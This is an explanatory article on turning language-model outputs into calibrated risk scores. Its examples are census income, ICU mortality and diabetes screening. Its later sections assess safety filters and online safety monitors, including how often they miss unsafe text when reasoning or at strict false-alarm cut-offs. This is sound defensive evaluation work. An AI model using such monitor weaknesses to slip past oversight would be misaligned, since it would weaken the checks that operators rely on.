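A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. An analyst can offer it two answers, A for "the event will happen" and B for "it will not", and use the probabilities of these two labels to compute the score P(A)/(P(A) + P(B)). If A has a probability of 0.3 and B has 0.5, the score is 0.375.

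The analyst can also ask the model for a probability and use the number it writes, such as "15%". Or the analyst can ask the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and use the share of answers that predict the event.

All of these scores can cluster near 0 and 1. Label probabilities probably do this partly because developers train models on many questions with one right answer, which rewards near-certainty. A model that reasons in writing before it answers has also often stated its conclusion already, so it gives the matching label a probability near 1. The probabilities that models write as numbers cluster at a few values. Training a model to write the recorded outcomes as its numbers would push those numbers towards 0 and 1, because every outcome is recorded as one or the other.

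The share of a model's repeated answers that predict an event reflects how consistently the model reaches that conclusion, not how often the event happens. If 20% of similar patients die, "survives" is still the best answer for each patient. A good model may give that answer every time, so the share predicting death would be 0%.

Researchers disagree about which kind of score is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that favour each of the three kinds, and finds that which kind does best can depend on how the comparison is measured, even for the same answers.

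### What instruction tuning does to the spread

Instruction tuning further trains a raw language model, or base model, to be an assistant that follows requests. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models, with and without instruction tuning, on US Census data. In the main task, the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from ten facts, such as age and sex. The table gives the ECE and AUC of some of these models for 160,000 people.

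| Model | ECE, label probabilities | AUC, label probabilities | ECE, written number | AUC, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

XGBoost, trained on data from 1.5 million people, had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUC of 0.90. Logistic regression trained on the same data had an AUC of 0.79, so these language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, without having seen any outcomes from the survey.

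The label probabilities of base models clustered around 50%, while those of tuned models were often near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well before and after tuning, but the tuned version was much more overconfident. The tuned versions of Gemma, a small Google model, gave almost everyone a high score. Their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.61 and 0.63, about the same as if they had predicted 100% for everyone when 37% earned more than the income threshold.

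Cruz and colleagues also varied how much information they gave the model, starting with two facts per person and adding two at a time. Income is hard to predict from race and place of birth, so a calibrated model's scores should be close together. The scores from the tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B were still widely spread, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

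Asking the models for a number improved calibration for most tuned models but slightly worsened their ranking. The models date from 2024, and the best calibrated one differed from task to task. Cruz and colleagues conclude that a model always needs to be checked against some local outcome data. They also found that two tuned models gave Black respondents scores that were on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than they gave Asian respondents with the same chance of a high income.

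### Reasoning before scoring

Newer models usually reason before they answer, which can make the crowding worse. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, whether each of 3,228 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The probability of its preferred label ranged from 50% to 100% when it answered immediately, but was at least 99.98% for every patient when it reasoned first. Sorting those later scores with cut-offs at a 2%, 5% and 10% risk of death would leave the two middle groups empty. In 71.7% of cases, the reasoning ended with an explicit verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die.

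Written numbers had a different problem, because many patients received the same one. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-120b gave 37% of patients the same number, and seven numbers covered 75% of all patients. For Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, seven numbers covered 87%. No cut-off can separate patients who share a number, just as none can separate patients on the same step of an isotonic regression.

Jang and colleagues also computed the share of ten answers that predicted death. The Brier score of this share was 0.211 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.519 for Qwen3-14B. About 13% of patients in the full dataset died, so predicting that rate for every patient would have given a score of about 0.115. A Brier score of 0.519 requires an average predicted risk of at least about 39%.

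To address this, Jang and colleagues train a model to write the case for survival and the case for death without giving a verdict, and then read the label probabilities. On five hospital datasets, a version of the small Qwen3-4B model trained on such examples had an average ECE of 0.180. Further training on its own reasoning and the recorded outcomes cut this to 0.038. Its average AUC was 0.873, compared with 0.870 for the best specialised model. The training data included extra copies of the rare events, so part of the 0.180 may have been an upward shift in the predicted probabilities, which a new intercept could have removed with less computation. The language model took 167 milliseconds per patient, while the specialised models averaged under 4 but don't write explanations.

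### Diabetes risk groups from a language model

The clearest example of calibrated risk groups from a language model is DIASENTINEL, a screening system built for a hospital in Taiwan. Shueh, Chen and colleagues (*DIASENTINEL*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B further on hospital records to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within a year. The score comes from the probabilities of two label tokens.

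The raw scores averaged 21.3%, but only 6.0% of patients developed diabetes. Platt scaling lowered the average to 6.0%. The fitted slope was 1.005, so the raw scores had the right spread but were too high, although Shueh and colleagues describe them as overconfident. The intercept of −1.57 divides every patient's odds by about 4.8. Extra diabetes cases in the training data would produce the same pattern.

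| Group | Patients | Mean predicted risk | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 3.5%) | 2,179 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.7% to 2.9% |
| Medium (3.5% to 5.6%) | 1,184 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.1% to 6.6% |
| High (5.6% or more) | 1,619 | 11.5% | 11.7% | 10.2% to 13.4% |

Every prediction is close to the observed rate. The groups clearly differ, based on intervals calculated here with the Wilson formula. On the raw scale, the same cut-offs would be about 15% and 22%.

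The table covers 4,982 patients, twice the number in the strict test set, so it seems to include the patients used to fit the map and choose the cut-offs. This matters little for the map, which has only two parameters, but more for the cut-offs. The researchers chose the lower cut-off so that at least 90% of future diabetes cases in the validation set would score above it, but in the table the upper two groups contain only about 84% of the cases.

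The model's AUC on the test set was 0.737, against 0.731 for XGBoost with the same records, and their intervals overlapped. XGBoost had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.211 against 0.146), which rewards a model for ranking events at the very top. The Brier scores were 0.054 and 0.053. The results from Shueh and colleagues therefore give little reason to prefer a language model for scoring risk from data already in table form, though the team also uses one to write the reports.

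### Filters for harmful requests and replies

A safety filter, or guard model, classifies a user's request or a chatbot's reply as harmful or not. Many of these filters are language models that output "safe" or "unsafe", and the probabilities of those labels give a score.

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine such filters on 12 public datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for replies. Several filters made most of their predictions with a confidence above 90%. Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the replies. Llama Guard, an early filter from Meta, had an ECE of 10.5% on replies from one chatbot and 49.4% on replies from another. Temperature scaling helped with replies. Contextual calibration, which estimates and removes a model's leaning towards one label without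 needing labelled cases, worked better for requests.

Calibration has improved unevenly in more recent filters. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 8.75%, but two of the most accurate filters had less reliable confidence. The filter in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) produces a score in one pass without reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 1.5%.

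Filter studies often compute ECE from the confidence in the predicted label, which can hide errors that matter for risk groups. Suppose half the cases score 0.95 and all of them are harmful, while the other half score 0.05 and 10% of them are harmful. The filter's confidence is 95% for every case and 95% of its labels are correct, so this ECE is zero, even though the low-scoring group has twice the risk its score indicates.

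### Estimating the chance of an unsafe reply

*ProbGuard* estimates, after the first few tokens of a reply, the chance that the finished reply will be unsafe, whereas filters usually judge text that already exists. To build its training targets, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) stopped a chatbot after 5 to 15 tokens, let it continue 16 times from the same point, and had a judge model label each result. If 4 of the 16 replies were unsafe, the target was 25%.

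ProbGuard uses the probabilities the chatbot gave to its 50 most likely tokens at each step, including words it could have written but didn't. Huang and colleagues trained it on 3,000 harmful prompts and tested it on three chatbots with 1,000 prompts from each of three datasets. Across the nine combinations of chatbot and dataset, its Brier score averaged 0.029 and its ECE 0.037, while the best of 13 other methods averaged 0.142 and 0.131. ProbGuard had the lowest error in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

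This Brier score compares the prediction with the sampled share rather than a single outcome of 0 or 1. It therefore leaves out the randomness of single outcomes, which no model can remove, so it isn't comparable with the Brier scores of medical models. Many of the rival filters were designed to judge the text they are given, not to forecast how it will continue, so part of the gap comes from the difference in task.

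Sixteen sampled continuations give only a rough training target for any one reply. If the true risk is 5%, all 16 will be safe 44% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that 3.6% of their safe-or-unsafe decisions changed when they used 128 samples instead. Training averages out much of this noise, but 16 samples are too few to tell whether a particular reply belongs in a 2% group or a 5% group.

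### When a judge model supplies the outcome

Unlike a death or a loan default, "unsafe" is a judgement, and in ProbGuard's case a model makes it. The predictions can therefore match that model's labels perfectly and still be wrong about what people would call unsafe.

Huang and colleagues compared their judge, CalibEval, with three general models on 1,000 replies labeled by the dataset's own annotators. The last column of the table shows how many replies each judge would flag if 5% were really unsafe, based on that judge's error rates.

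| Judge | Unsafe replies flagged | Safe replies flagged | All replies flagged if 5% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalibEval | 94.4% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 39.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 41.4% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 49.0% | 51.4% |

Even with the best judge, the measured risk is about twice the true one, and a chatbot that never wrote anything unsafe would still have a measured rate of 5.8%. A "low" group under 5% would be nearly impossible to fill. If d is the share of unsafe replies flagged and f the share of safe ones, the true share can be recovered as

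true share = (flagged share − f)/(d − f).

For CalibEval, (0.102 − 0.058)/(0.944 − 0.058) gives 5% again. The correction works for a group's average only if the judge errs as often on that group's replies as on others. For example, a judge that always misreads one kind of medical question as risky will put replies to it in too high a group.

The large gap between the general models and the annotators may reflect a stricter idea of "unsafe" as well as mistakes. To interpret a 5% risk from such a system, readers need to know whose definition of "unsafe" it follows. Huang and colleagues could strengthen the evidence by having people label a random sample of replies from each band of predicted risk.

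### Harmful requests are rare

Test sets for filters usually contain many harmful requests, while real traffic may contain very few. Suppose a filter is calibrated on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, then used on traffic in which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. In the test set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is harmful. In real traffic, the base odds fall from 1 to 1/999, so the odds for a request with the same score are 9/999, a risk of about 0.9%.

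| Score on the balanced test set | Risk if 1 in 100 requests is harmful | Risk if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The difference between scores of 0.99 and 0.999 hardly matters on the test set, but when the event is much rarer in use, it can separate a 9% risk from a 50% risk. Filters whose scores cluster at 1 can't distinguish these risks.

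The share of a filter's alarms that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. The model flagged 73.6% of the harmful prompts and 4.8% of the harmless ones, so 99.3% of its alarms were correct. Among a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful, the same rates would produce 736 correct alarms and about 48,000 false ones, so only 1.5% of alarms would be correct.

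Better filters make fewer mistakes, but many of their interventions can still be mistaken when attacks are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a defence against fraudulent interactions that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of harmless interactions pass. If 0.1% of interactions are attacks, 47.4% of its interventions are correct. The paper recommends checking only high-value moments, such as large transfers, where attacks are a larger share of the cases.

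These corrections assume that harmless requests in real use get the same scores as harmless test cases. If the test includes many harmless questions chosen to look dangerous, there will be fewer false alarms in real use than the test predicts. An operator therefore needs scores from a large sample of its own harmless traffic. A filter with no false alarms on 600 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, which in the example would mean about 6,000 false alarms per million requests.

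The operator also needs the base rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates it by category from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and multiplies it by the share of requests that a model fails to refuse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares preregistered predictions of the rate in each category for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with the rates observed between 7 and 21 days after release. The predictions were more accurate than a baseline taken from the previous deployment.

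### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

Many operators set a cut-off without using probabilities. They score a set of harmless cases and place the cut-off so that, for example, 1% of those cases score above it. This doesn't require calibration or a base rate, but the score must have enough distinct values near the cut-off.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's scores harder to sort into risk groups. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to detect unsafe text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it found 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered at once and 13.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning did make it more accurate at the ordinary cut-off of 0.5, but it then gave near-certain scores even to its errors, so they ranked alongside its correct alarms. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from a filter that reasons were at 0 or 1, and that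 the filter kept only about a tenth of its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Written confidence did worse than label probabilities. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B, label probabilities identified 30.6% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 16.8% with it, compared with 10.0% and 15.5% for written confidence. On several datasets, written confidence identified none, which Chegini and colleagues attribute to the model writing only a few different values.

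A cut-off that lets through 1% of a sample may let through more in use. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, add a statistical guarantee. With n harmless calibration cases and a limit ε, they allow a cut-off only if

(n/(n + 1)) × (share of false alarms) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 harmless calibration cases and a false-alarm limit of 1%, the cut-off may flag at most 9 of them. With 99 cases, it must flag none. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1% on average over possible calibration samples. A stricter version keeps it there for a chosen share of samples, such as 90%, but needs more cases or a higher cut-off.

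The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. It also limits only false alarms, so the filter may still miss many unsafe cases. Schirmer and colleagues used Llama Guard's scores on conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, and detected fewer than 80% of the unsafe ones. A filter trained for the task on another dataset detected nearly all. Their method can also guarantee a limit on missed cases, but this causes more false alarms.

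### When each approach is enough

A fixed false-alarm rate is enough when every alarm leads to the same action and the main limit is how many harmless users the operator may interrupt or how many cases reviewers can read. It stays valid when harmful requests become more common, as long as harmless requests don't change. Schirmer and colleagues' version suits an operator who has promised to keep false alarms under a limit.

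Several such cut-offs divide texts into groups, but they don't show the risk in each group. With reasoning, the filter of Chegini and colleagues found 13.8%, 32.2% and 46.0% of unsafe texts at false-alarm rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. If these averages held for a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the groups would look like this.

| Group, by false-alarm rate | Requests | Harmful | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
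| Top 1% of harmless scores | 10,128 | 138 | 1.4% |
| 1% to 3% | 20,164 | 184 | 0.9% |
| 3% to 5% | 20,118 | 138 | 0.7% |
| The rest | 949,590 | 540 | 0.06% |

A scheme with its first cut-off at 2% would label all four groups "low", although the top group has 14 times the base rate. More than half of the harmful requests are in the last group. Reviewers could estimate the top group's rate from a random sample of 1,000 of its requests, which would contain about 14 harmful ones. The last group is much harder to check, because a sample of 10,000 would contain only about six.

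Calibrated probabilities are needed when the label states a risk, when the operator weighs harms against each other, or when different levels of risk lead to different actions. If letting one harmful request through is as bad as blocking 99 harmless ones, blocking makes sense above a risk of 1%. In the balanced test set above, that risk corresponds to a score of 0.91 if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, but 0.5 if 1 in 100 is. An operator who fixed the false-alarm rate would keep the same cut-off in both cases, and could not tell from the scores that the right cut-off had changed.
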